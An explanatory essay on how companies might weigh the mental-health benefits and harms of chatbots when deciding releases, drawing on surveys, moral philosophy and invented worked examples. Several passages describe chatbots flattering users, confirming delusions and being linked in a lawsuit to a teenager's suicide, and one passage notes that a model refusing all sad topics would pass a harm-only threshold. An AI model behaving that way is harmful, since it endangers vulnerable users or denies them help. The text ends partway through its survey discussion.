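# Weighing chatbot mental-health benefits against harms in release decisions

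## What a release threshold counts

Many people talk to chatbots about their troubles, and some feel better for it. In other cases, relatives, doctors or plaintiffs have linked the conversations to a suicide or a psychotic episode. A company's decision to launch or withdraw a model affects both groups. The company has to settle, openly or by default, whether to base that decision on the harms alone or to weigh the harms against the benefits.

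Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend on whom a survey asks. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 10% of US adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Use is more common among young people. A RAND Corporation survey, reported by The Washington Times (2026), found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reports still higher figures, between 24% and 48.7%, from surveys that cover only people who already use language models.

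### The products and who releases them

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write code and suggest recipes, and emotional support is one use among many. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a persona to befriend or fall in love with. Their makers did not build them as treatment, but users confide in them and turn to them against loneliness, as *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes. Then there are purpose-built therapy bots, for example Woebot, or Ash, which Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*. It would be natural to assume that the purpose-built kind is safer. So far the evidence is thin: the psychiatrist John Torous and his colleagues found no meaningful advantage in safety or performance for smaller models tuned to mental health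 over large general ones, as Eck (2026) reports in *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?*

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its makers intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) explains that the agency judges this intent by what the maker says about the product and how it designs and distributes it. The agency does not review most of the wellness apps on sale. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI, and that commercial chatbots were still outside its remit. The FDA (2026) had asked for views on generative AI in devices that August, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported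 that it received hundreds of comments.

The company, then, decides whether to release a general chatbot or a companion app. State laws constrain it, but experts in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* call those laws a patchwork that changes often. The National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) reports that the White House has urged Congress to override much of state AI regulation.

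A release decision is a choice to launch, keep, restrict or withdraw a model or feature. Leaving a model online after reports of harm is also a release decision. A release threshold is a measured level that a model must meet, or stay below, to be released. Leading AI companies already use thresholds, but mostly for capabilities such as help with biological weapons, and they set the levels themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that in aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Capability is also a poor guide to what happens to distressed users, because measuring how well a model comforts people doesn't show how many end up better or worse. A risk threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, is better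 suited to this problem.

### Three rules

Let *H* be the harm a release causes and *B* the benefit, over the same users and period. Three rules cover most of the positions people take.

- Harm-only rule: release if *H* < *h*, where *h* is a limit that someone fixes in advance. People helped earn the model no credit.
- Net rule: release if *B* − *H* > 0.
- Capped net rule: release only if both conditions hold, *H* < *h* and *B* − *H* > 0. In the first condition *H* covers severe harm only, such as deaths and psychotic episodes.

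Benefits can still affect a harm-only rule through the choice of *h*. Koessler and colleagues note that safety guidance often forbids using benefits to justify a risk above the unacceptable level, and they read this as advice about applying a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold should consider benefits, and can choose a looser limit when they are larger. The dispute between the harm-only rule and the net rule is therefore over whether a company may count the people it helped after it has seen the harm figures.

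The capped net rule resembles the way British nuclear regulators limit risk. They treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the gain. The nuclear rule weighs the cost of further safety measures in this range, whereas a capped net rule weighs the help that users receive, but under both rules no benefit can justify exceeding the upper limit. For AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unresolved whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model whose other risks are tolerable.

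Any limit also needs a denominator. Aviation counts catastrophic failures per flight-hour, and the nuclear industry counts accidents per reactor-year. If a company measures a chatbot's harm per message, a model that keeps people talking twice as long can harm the same number of people while halving the measured rate. Harm per user over some months is harder to manipulate, though it takes longer to observe.

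### What the symbols have to measure

Both *B* and *H* must be effects of the release. Attributable harm is harm that would not have happened without the chatbot, rather than any harm to someone who used one. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide in any given week whatever the software does, so judging by a raw count of user deaths would rule out any widely used product.

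Prevalence is the share of users or messages showing a given sign in a given period. OpenAI's figure of more than a million ChatGPT users a week with signs of possible suicide planning is a prevalence figure. It measures the size of the group at risk, not whether the model made those people worse or better. Prevalence can fall without anyone getting better if distressed people stop using the product. Case reports can describe in detail a plausible path from conversation to death, but Diel and colleagues class them as neither representative of users nor proof of cause.

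The same test applies to benefits. People often start using a therapy bot at a low point, and some would have recovered without it. Van Swearingen and colleagues tracked changes in individual Ash users over their first four weeks, but this before-and-after comparison can't separate the bot's effect from ordinary recovery.

One way to define *B* and *H* exactly is to compare each user's life with the release and without it. *B* is the sum of the differences for everyone who is better off with the release, and *H* is the sum for everyone who is worse off. An averted death therefore belongs in *B*. A company that subtracts it from the deaths in *H* has turned its harm-only rule into a net rule for deaths. A randomised trial estimates the average effect, which is (*B* − *H*) divided by the number of participants. An average of zero could mean that the bot did nothing, or that it helped a hundred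 people and harmed a hundred others to the same degree. The average is enough to apply the net rule, but applying the other two requires knowing the size of *H* by itself.

Subtraction also requires a common scale. A harm-only rule needs a way to add deaths to psychotic episodes, or else a separate limit for each. The net rule needs to put a death on the same scale as, say, a month of milder depression in many people. Maritime regulators borrowed their scale from aviation, using that industry's ratio of benefit to fatalities and estimating the benefit from company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because revenue misses many social benefits. For companion apps, revenue could also count harm as benefit, since users who cannot stop talking to the app keep paying. A single score could also hide how uncertain its parts are.

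### Compared with what

The comparator is the alternative that *B* and *H* take as their baseline: no chatbot, the previous model, a human service or a safer design. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the choice of comparator can change the sign of an effect as well as its size. In one experiment he discusses, people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with the language model GPT-3, while people who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not. Talking to an anonymous stranger reduced loneliness about as much as GPT-3 did, but the study did not test time spent with a friend.

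An invented example shows how this affects a release decision. It covers 1,000 distressed users over one month, and every gain and loss is the same size. Compared with no chatbot, the previous model leaves 100 of them better off and 5 worse off. The new model helps the same 100 plus another 10, and harms the same 5 plus another 15.

| Comparator | *B* | *H* | *B* − *H* | Net rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
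| No chatbot | 110 | 20 | +90 | release |
| Previous model | 10 | 15 | −5 | do not release |

The model and its users are the same in both rows. Comparing the new model with no chatbot credits it with helping 100 people whom the old one was already helping. The harm-only rule has the same problem because *H* also differs between the rows, so a limit of 18 would block the model in the first row and pass it in the second.

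The right comparator depends on the decision. For a first launch, it is whatever users would do without the product. One person's alternative to a therapy bot might be months on a waiting list, while another's might be talking to a sister. For an upgrade, it is the model already online. For a withdrawal, it is whatever users would turn to next, which may be a rival's chatbot. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies use their rivals as a baseline, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

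Comparison with a safer design deserves more weight than it usually gets. Tappin criticises a study in which people discussed a real quarrel with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. Those who got the flatterer felt more in the right and less inclined to apologise. He objects that this does not measure how much flattering chatbots harm society, since most people would otherwise have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might flatter them too. He is right about society as a whole, but a company chooses between designs, so comparing two designs is close to the right test for its decision. The test is not exact because, in one of the experiments, the researchers had told the alternative chatbot to regard the user's conduct as unjustified, and no company would ship that. The comparison should be with a design that the company has or could build at reasonable cost, because someone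 can always imagine a safer one and no model would ever pass.

### What goes into *B* and *H*

Some of the things that a company might count matter in themselves. Others are signs, which matter because of what they may lead to.

| Candidate | Outcome or sign |
|---|---|
| Benefit: symptom relief | Outcome |
| Benefit: less loneliness | Outcome, though it may last an hour or a year |
| Benefit: a referral taken up | Sign; the helpline or clinician may or may not help |
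| Benefit: a death averted | Outcome, visible only as a difference in rates |
| Harm: a death | Outcome |
| Harm: psychosis, new or worse | Outcome |
| Harm: emotional reliance | Outcome once relationships, duties or wellbeing suffer; long hours of use alone are a sign |
| Harm: delayed care | Sign; the harm is what happens during the delay |

A chatbot makes a referral when it directs a user to a helpline, a clinician or a trusted person. A company can count the referrals its model displays far more easily than it can learn what happened to the users, so the count serves as a surrogate outcome, an easy measure used in place of the one that matters. The two measures can differ widely. Eck describes a 2024 review in which Torous and colleagues found 14 mental health apps, with more than 3.5 million downloads between them, that gave wrong or nonworking crisis numbers.

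The scored replies in companies' pre-release tests are also signs of possible harm. Diel and colleagues, who reviewed 119 articles, distinguish harms to users from safety failures in a chatbot's output, such as false information or a poor response to a crisis, which may lead to such harms. Either can occur without the other. A user may ignore a bad reply, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes people who deteriorate without any overtly unsafe message, through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from others.

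Benefits are currently measured better than harms. Psychiatrists commonly treat a four-point fall on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, as clinically significant. Torous told Eck that the field agrees suicide is the worst harm but has no clear definitions of lesser harms. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a systematic review that found only two trials explicitly monitoring adverse events. Because few researchers have looked for harm, *H* looks small in this literature.

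Even careful monitoring can miss serious events. Woebot's maker had a safety committee chaired by an external physician and a set procedure for judging each event's severity and cause. Alison Darcy, who describes the system in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, reports no serious adverse events among more than 1.5 million people. But in a group that large, some people will be hospitalized or die whatever app they use, so the count of zero reflects which events reached the company more than how many occurred.

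Public opinion can't replace measurements of *B* and *H*. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, 17% think the reverse, and 33% are unsure. The respondents were judging other people's lives, and they had no more access to *B* and *H* than the companies do.

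A last difficulty is whose outcomes to include. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 first-hand and second-hand reports and recorded emotional support or mental health as a reason for use in only 34 of them. People who volunteer such reports are not a random sample, but a company that measured benefits and harms only among users seeking support would have missed most of these cases.

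## Whether help to many can offset severe harm to a few

Even a company that knew *B* and *H* exactly would have to decide whether it may subtract one from the other when the people helped and the people harmed are different people. Experts disagree about that. For *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 experts about what responsible design means for chatbots that people use for their wellbeing without a clinician. They first interviewed eleven experts in health technology or its design and seven in ethics, law or policy. They then read more than 100 US policy documents on drugs, supplements and health services, and finally took their tentative findings to six experts in clinical care or research and some of the original group. They deliberately left out patients and users, so the study doesn't show what the people at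 risk would accept.

The experts agreed that a tool's risks should be in proportion to the benefits it guarantees. They disagreed about what that means when many people benefit and a few may die. Most experts from medicine, health policy and health technology thought wide benefits could justify rare severe harm. A psychiatric nurse practitioner gave the example of lamotrigine, a bipolar disorder drug that has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious skin reaction that can be fatal. She tells her patients about the risk, and some may reasonably accept it rather than go untreated. Others, mainly from ethics and human-centred design, had strong reservations. One, a health technology researcher, mentioned the teenager whose death a lawsuit blames on Character.AI, and asked whether "for most people, it's fine" is the best anyone can do.

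The majority accepted this tradeoff on the condition that a tool exists that resembles a breakthrough drug, one that cures a severe and otherwise untreatable illness and carries a label explaining its dangers. They were much less enthusiastic about tools whose makers can't explain how the tools help, a group in which Cooper and colleagues include off-the-shelf ChatGPT. None of the experts offered such a tool as an example of responsible design.

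Cooper and colleagues suggest three alternatives to weighing totals across a population. The first, a rights-based approach, is to decide which human rights must stay inviolable whatever the benefits. In a release decision, this would work much like the fixed ceiling in a capped net rule. The second, a value-based approach, is to treat the problem as a conflict between letting informed adults choose and protecting their health. This describes the conflict well but doesn't resolve it. The third, a public health approach, is to judge whether the tools strengthen or weaken a society's ability to get through an emergency, on the ground that many mental health conditions spread socially. This still requires adding up gains and losses, but over more people.

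### The cost of withholding help

The argument that help to many can offset severe harm to a few starts with people who have no other help. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is a chatbot therapist better than nothing?* (2026), Matthew Nock, one of four Harvard mental health experts on a panel, argued that people are dying now and that many with mental disorders have no access to care. He would give them the best treatment available, test it and keep improving it. Another panellist, Elizabeth Lunbeck, replied that a chatbot is a problem if it keeps someone from seeking help. Her reply implies that, for a person who would otherwise have seen a doctor, the chatbot should be compared with a doctor's care rather than with no care.

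A harm-only rule can also favor a useless model, such as one that refuses to discuss anything sad. This model makes nobody worse off than they would be with no chatbot, so *H* is zero and it passes any threshold. But people whom the previous model helped lose that help. A company that looks only for dangerous replies will find none and conclude that the refusing model is its safest. A harm-only rule protects the people who lose help only if the company compares the new model with the previous one and counts lost help as a harm.

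Defenders of the harm-only rule can answer that a threshold only limits what a company may release, and that the company has its own reasons to make the product useful. That is true of the product as a whole, but less convincing for distressed users of a general chatbot, who may be a small share of its customers. The company loses little by turning them away, and it avoids bad publicity.

A deeper difficulty is that nearly everything people do carries some risk to others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, Bob benefits every day from his own and other people's driving, until a careful driver kills him. He would have been better off if driving had been banned, and his loss is far greater than the inconvenience a ban would have caused anyone else. If the greatest individual loss always decided the matter, no city could permit driving. Fried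 (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that principles that truly refuse to add up harms and benefits work only in a few unusual cases and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

This is a good argument against setting the limit *h* at zero, but it doesn't show that a company may subtract benefits from harms without restriction. Someone who sets *h* above zero because of the product's benefits can still insist that only certain benefits count, or that they count only up to a point.

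### One life or several

Philosophers who object to offsetting harm to some people with benefits to others often appeal, following John Rawls, to the separateness of persons. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation for the sake of her later health because she gets both the pain and the benefit. If someone else gets the pain, no one's life includes both. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's example of two people in a room who each have a toothache of the same intensity. You may say that there is twice as much pain in the room, but no one is suffering twice as much.

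A total can matter even if no one experiences it. Two deaths are worse than one, even though no single person suffers both. But the objection still points to a difference between weighing harm against benefit within one person and doing so across people, and the experts' examples differ in this way. A patient who takes lamotrigine bears the risk and may also get the relief. In the Character.AI case, the teenager died, while the comfort went to millions of other users. A psychiatrist could consistently accept the lamotrigine tradeoff and reject the Character.AI one.

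In *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms*, a July 2026 discussion paper from the Centre for Mental Health, Gilbert gives an example from his own life of benefits and harms falling on the same person. ChatGPT helped him recognise that he had withdrawal symptoms after he cut his dose of an anti-anxiety drug, and helped him plan later reductions. He then relied on it more and more for reassurance, until his therapist told him to stop using it. He still uses it, mostly to look back over his day. It is hard to judge whether the benefits were worth the harms, but he is the right person to do so because no one else was harmed for his benefit.

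Even when the benefits and harms fall on the same person, they can come at different times. A chatbot can comfort a user tonight and leave her emotionally reliant on it months later. A company that measures only the comfort will misjudge the net effect on her.

### Many small gains and one death

Some people who accept that numbers matter still deny that enough small gains can outweigh a death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject, and he lets people object only on their own behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a choice between letting an innocent person be electrocuted and interrupting a televised match that millions are enjoying. No viewer would lose anything comparable, so the person should be saved however large the audience is. By the same reasoning, slightly improving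 a million people's evenings would not outweigh one suicide.

But a chatbot's benefits may include averted deaths, in which case the benefits and harms are of the same kind. John Taurek's rescue case tests whether the number of people saved matters at all. The tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock. If the lifeguard considers each swimmer's claim separately, all six claims are equal, and tossing a coin seems fair because it gives each swimmer an even chance. Most people think the lifeguard should save the five. Scanlon tries to justify this without adding up claims. He argues that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, so a lifeguard who then tosses a coin is acting as if the other four weren't there.

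Counting people only to break ties still gives strange results when harms are nearly equal. In a case the encyclopedia draws from Derek Parfit, either one person will suffer agony for a hundred years, or a million people will suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has the strongest individual complaint because their agony would last a day longer, so a strict follower of Scanlon would let the million suffer.

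Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, describes a middle position called partial aggregation, on which many somewhat less serious harms can together outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. This fits most people's judgements about both the match and the agony. For *B*, it means a company would have to sort its benefits by size before adding them. Averted deaths could count against deaths, and so perhaps could months of severe depression lifted. An hour of less loneliness could not, even if a hundred million people had one, though the company could count any suicides those hours prevented.

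The weak point of partial aggregation is that it doesn't specify which benefits are trivial and which are serious. Clinicians have a convention for when a drop in a patient's score on the PHQ-9 questionnaire counts as significant, but it wasn't designed for deciding whether such improvements can be weighed against a loss of life.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Preventing one death may not offset causing another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which a driver is taking five people to hospital for anti-venom and someone is blocking the road. Most people think the driver may not run over that person to save the five. If causing a death needs that much more justification than failing to prevent one, a chatbot that averts five suicides and causes one is not acceptable just because it prevents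 more deaths than it causes.

James Rachels argued that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it makes no moral difference in itself. In his example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath, while another, who came to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first. Warren Quinn answers that the distinction affects how strong a reason someone needs to justify the act, and neither man has any such reason. This seems right, and Quinn's version is the one that matters to a company, because a company can always offer some justification.

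It is harder to say what counts as causing harm. A model that encourages a suicidal user has contributed something to the death, while a model that misses a veiled hint has failed to help, as a busy friend might. When the comparison is with no chatbot, such failures don't count toward *H* unless the user would otherwise have told someone who would have noticed. They do count when the comparison is with a human service, so the calculation already reflects part of the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. The company wrote neither message itself, and the encyclopedia reports Fiona Woollard's view that responsibility for what machines do depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish.

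Philosophers disagree about whether withdrawing a model does harm to the users who rely on it or merely allows it. According to Jeff McMahan, someone who removes a protection merely allows the harm that follows if he provided the protection himself and it either needs his continued effort or hasn't yet begun to work. A chatbot company provides the model and has to keep paying to run it, so McMahan would probably class switching it off as allowing harm. Other philosophers class every removal of a barrier as doing harm, or put such cases in a category of their own. Withdrawal is also harder to defend if the company encouraged the reliance, because users who gave up friends or a therapist for the chatbot don't return to where they started when it goes away.

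Leaving a harmful model online is a different case. Jason Hanna imagines someone who poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who drinks from it every afternoon. If she must choose between giving the warning and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems that she must give the warning, because she created the danger. A company doesn't mean to harm anyone, but the priority doesn't seem to depend on intent. Once it learns that its model is endangering particular users, protecting them comes before helping an equal number of others.

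Companies can also say that if they withdrew a model, its users would move to a rival's worse one. Compared with that outcome, the harm attributable to the company's model may be zero. In an example from Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots a man whom a second assassin would otherwise have shot at the same moment. The first assassin still killed him, even though he would have died anyway. So the rival's model is relevant to how many people will die if the company withdraws its own, but it doesn't settle whether the company has wronged the users who die while its model is available.

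An unlimited ban on causing harm leads back to Fried's problem. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so a strong enough ban would require us to do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that what matters is whether an act, judged beforehand, raises anyone's risk of harm. The best-known defence of risky but useful policies also starts from each person's risk as judged beforehand.

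### A risk in each person's own interest

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, tries to show that we may sometimes adopt a policy that will certainly lead to deaths, without ever setting one person's gain against another's loss. His main example, which Rüger sets out in detail, is a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus paralyses one of each child's legs.
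- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none. About 1,000 children will die, and nobody can say which.
- Vaccine 3 protects 999,000 children completely and is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already name from their genes.

Judging the vaccines by their results (*ex post*) favours Vaccine 1, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick judges them by each child's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*). If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to each child and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Every parent who cared only about their own child would therefore pick Vaccine 2. Even if a child dies, the doctors can tell the family that they chose what was best for that child at the time. They couldn't say this to the families of the 1,000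 named children under Vaccine 3, who stood to gain nothing from it. Frick therefore ranks Vaccine 3 below Vaccine 1, although it leads to about as many deaths as Vaccine 2.

This is the best defence of the majority's view in the interview study. It explains why lamotrigine is acceptable and why Bob can't reasonably object in advance to driving. For chatbots, it is stricter than the net rule because each user's expected gain has to exceed their own expected loss.

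The vaccine case justifies more risk than the chatbot case for two reasons. First, Vaccine 2 kills nobody, since the children it fails die of the virus, while a chatbot that feeds a delusion adds a new danger. Second, every child dies without a vaccine, so almost any vaccine is worth having, whereas most chatbot users would go on much as before without the chatbot. A small benefit can justify only a tiny risk. On the same ten-point scale, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death cancels out a gain of 0.01 points, because 0.001 × 10 = 0.01.

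### When the company can tell who is at risk

The average effect of a chatbot can be positive even if it does some users more harm than good. The figures below are invented and use the same scale, with a death counted as a loss of 10 points.

| Users | Number | Expected gain each | Risk of death | Expected loss each | Balance each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With known warning signs | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 500 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
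| Everyone else | 99,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | +0.0999 |
| Average | 100,000 | 0.0991 | about 1 in 33,000 | 0.0003 | +0.0988 |

This model easily passes the net rule but fails Frick's test, because the thousand users with warning signs can expect to be worse off with it. About two of the three expected deaths are among them. Their position resembles that of the named children under Vaccine 3.

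Frick allows decision-makers to go by the average if finding out who is at special risk would be very expensive. They can tell each child that the vaccine was very likely to help, based on what they could learn about that child within justifiable spending limits. An AI company has a weaker claim to this exception because it already has users' conversations, and Cooper and colleagues note that ChatGPT monitors them for signs of suicidal thoughts. Detectors make mistakes, and new users have no history to go on, so the company still can't identify everyone at special risk. But if it uses a detector to distinguish between users, it can't describe everyone's risk as 1 in 33,000.

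Rüger thinks that ignorance shouldn't excuse anyone. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where flying glass will leave each hostage slightly but permanently disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, Frick's theory implies that you should spare her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, and each has a higher expected well-being if the villain shoots at that one (9.62 against 9.52). The theory then implies that you should let somebody die so that 25 people avoid a minor injury. Rüger can't see how making the glass opaque could matter that much.

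He has a point, and it applies directly to companies, because a rule that excuses ignorance gives them a reason not to look for risks. He prefers to judge by results while allowing for how likely they are, but this approach has trouble with the cases of Bob and the careful driver unless it includes some concern for overall wellbeing. A workable compromise is to treat a risk as identified whenever the company could identify it at reasonable cost, whether or not it has done so.

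Identifying people at risk doesn't have to prevent a release, since it usually gives the company another option. In the invented example, the company could restrict the feature for the thousand users with warning signs and keep it for everyone else. Each of the thousand would lose a gain of 0.01 but avoid an expected loss of 0.02. Another of Kamm's cases also supports protecting people once they are identified. Many people think that a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed, but that it may not forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian she can see. Launching a model is like the speeding policy. Once the company's system has flagged a crisis conversation, the company is like the driver who sees the pedestrian, and benefits to other users are no reason not to intervene.

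Even Frick limits the priority he gives to people at known risk. He would rescue one trapped miner rather than spend the money cutting 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, although the safety work would be expected to save two lives. If the work covered 1,000 other miners, it would be expected to save 20, and there he concedes that his theory goes too far and that the greater loss of life has to count. It would also have to count if a company could protect a few users only by withdrawing a model that was preventing many deaths, though the company would need good evidence that the model was preventing them.

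### Consent

Frick's argument doesn't need consent, since none of the children in the vaccine case agreed to anything. Consent adds permission to take a risk that others might think unwise. The lamotrigine patient is told about the risk and given an estimate of how likely it is. Nobody has explained the risk to someone who opened a chatbot to plan a holiday and ended up talking about her divorce, and the company couldn't give her an estimate because nobody knows how likely the harm is.

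Most of the experts Cooper and colleagues interviewed thought that adults are responsible for how they use a tool if its makers have informed them honestly. Scanlon's work offers a defence of this view. In his example, city officials have to remove hazardous waste, which will release harmful dust. They deliver leaflets and put up barriers, but one resident, made curious by the warnings, climbs over and damages her lungs. She has no claim on the city, because it gave her a real opportunity to stay safe. In a variant, the officials know that fewer people would get hurt if they removed the waste in secret. Most people still think they should give the warnings, because the secret plan gives nobody a chance to avoid the harm.

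A warning can have value even when it doesn't reduce injuries, but it can't do as much to justify the risk from chatbots as it does for the waste. One interviewee, a digital health professor, compared chatbot warnings to the nutrition label on a packet of crisps, which people read and then go on eating. Warnings also rely on the reader's judgement, which psychosis impairs. The curious resident knew that the barrier marked a danger, but a user whose delusion the chatbot has confirmed may believe that the warning is meant for other people. For children and people in crisis, consent can do little to justify the risk, so the company has to show that the risk is in their interest.

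### Who gains and who is harmed

The invented table assumes that users at high risk gain less than others, which may be wrong. Gilbert cites a 2026 US poll in which 30% of uninsured adults had relied on AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. The figures were 21% for Black adults, 19% for Hispanic adults and 12% for white adults. If the health system has failed these people, they may have the most to gain, and Nock's argument applies most strongly to them. But Gilbert fears that they will be "left to their own devices" while wealthier people pay for services that combine a chatbot with a clinician.

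Gilbert points to research suggesting that people with psychosis, paranoia or severe isolation face greater risks, partly because a chatbot that agrees too readily can reinforce mistaken beliefs. Some of these people are also among those who could benefit. An uninsured man with early psychosis, for example, may have more to gain from a good referral than almost anyone, but he may also be among the most easily harmed by a flattering companion chatbot. Gilbert admits that nobody knows how much harm the most vulnerable users are suffering, and good data are also missing on deprivation, disability and severe mental illness. He reports one encouraging preliminary study, in which a self-referral chatbot in the English health service helped increase referrals among Asian and Black British people. That chatbot led people to human care, so the study provides little evidence about chatbots that people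 use in place of it.

Several interviewees in Cooper and colleagues' study treated fairness as part of safety. They held that a tool that promises relief from specific symptoms isn't safe and effective unless it is safe and effective for every demographic group. This would be a very demanding release threshold, because estimates for small groups are noisy and some group will nearly always look worse off by chance. A company could still report *B* and *H* separately for the groups it has reason to worry about, and it would then have to defend any positive total that included losses for one of them.

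Public health has long faced a version of this conflict. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that saving the most people and saving those most at risk can call for different policies. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that judging policies by each person's prospects beforehand matches our intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not all, and he doubts that this approach can supply a whole ethics of risk.

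Some of the people at risk never use the product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with air travel and dies when debris falls from a passing plane. The parents of a user who dies are in a similar position, as is anyone a deluded user attacks. The best defense of imposing this risk on Jeb is that he too benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own aims, even at some small risk to others. That defense works if the risks and benefits of many activities roughly even out over a lifetime. It is much weaker for a family that has already gone without a doctor and now also bears the risks of a chatbot used in place of one.

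## What users report and how they fare over months

The simplest way to estimate *B* is to ask users whether a chatbot helped them. Two surveys are cited most often as evidence of benefit, one of students who used Replika and the other of Americans aged 12 to 21 who had asked any chatbot for advice.

For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues emailed randomly chosen people from a list of Replika users in late 2021. Only students aged 18 or over who had used the app for more than a month could take part. The survey took 40 to 60 minutes, and the 1,006 people who completed it each received a $20 gift card. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI funded the study with a seed grant, which the researchers acknowledged in an *Author Correction* (2024).

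Maples and colleagues asked participants thirteen open questions about what was happening in their lives, what they thought Replika was and what had resulted from using it. Thirty participants wrote, without being asked about suicide, that the app had stopped them from attempting it. The researchers sorted the answers into four outcomes: companionship, therapeutic help, a change in how someone lived or thought, and an averted suicide attempt. All four are benefits, and 36.7% of participants reported none of them. The researchers had no matching list of harms. They mention, as isolated complaints, one participant who felt dependent on the app and two who disliked its sexual conversations.

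The survey of young people had a better sample. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) used two panels that recruit US households at random. The researchers contacted 2,125 young people in February and March 2025, and 1,058 replied. Of those, 13.1% said they had sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and 92.7% of that group called the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers worked for RAND, hospitals and universities, and none listed a post at a chatbot company.

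Because the panels are random samples, McBain and colleagues can reasonably scale up 13.1% to about 5.4 million young Americans. Around five million of them would presumably call the advice helpful, but that estimate is rough because it rests on only about 100 respondents. It also reflects only their opinions, as the survey didn't cover what happened to them afterwards. Nor did it cover diagnoses, so someone who reported feeling nervous could have had an anxiety disorder or an exam the next day.

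The team repeated the survey in November 2025, this time separating the two favourable answers. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), 25.0% of users found the advice very helpful and 66.7% found it somewhat helpful. The researchers warn that users may be rating the chatbot's flattery rather than the quality of its advice. They also added "stressed" to the list of feelings, which may explain some of the rise in use to 19.2%.

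### From 30 students to 25 million users

Replika had almost 25 million users, according to Maples and colleagues. Applying the 3% (30 out of 1,006) to that total gives about 750,000 people, roughly as many as die by suicide worldwide in a year, which makes the extrapolation suspect. A review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), nevertheless extends the 3% in this direction by listing it under "population-level reach" as a share of Replika users, without mentioning that the 1,006 were all students who had kept the app for over a month.

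The first problem is the sample, which excluded anyone who deleted Replika in the first month. People who like an app are also probably more willing to spend an hour answering questions about it. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias but don't report how many people they emailed. If they emailed 10,000, they know of 30 cases among 10,000 users, and the true share could be as low as 0.3%.

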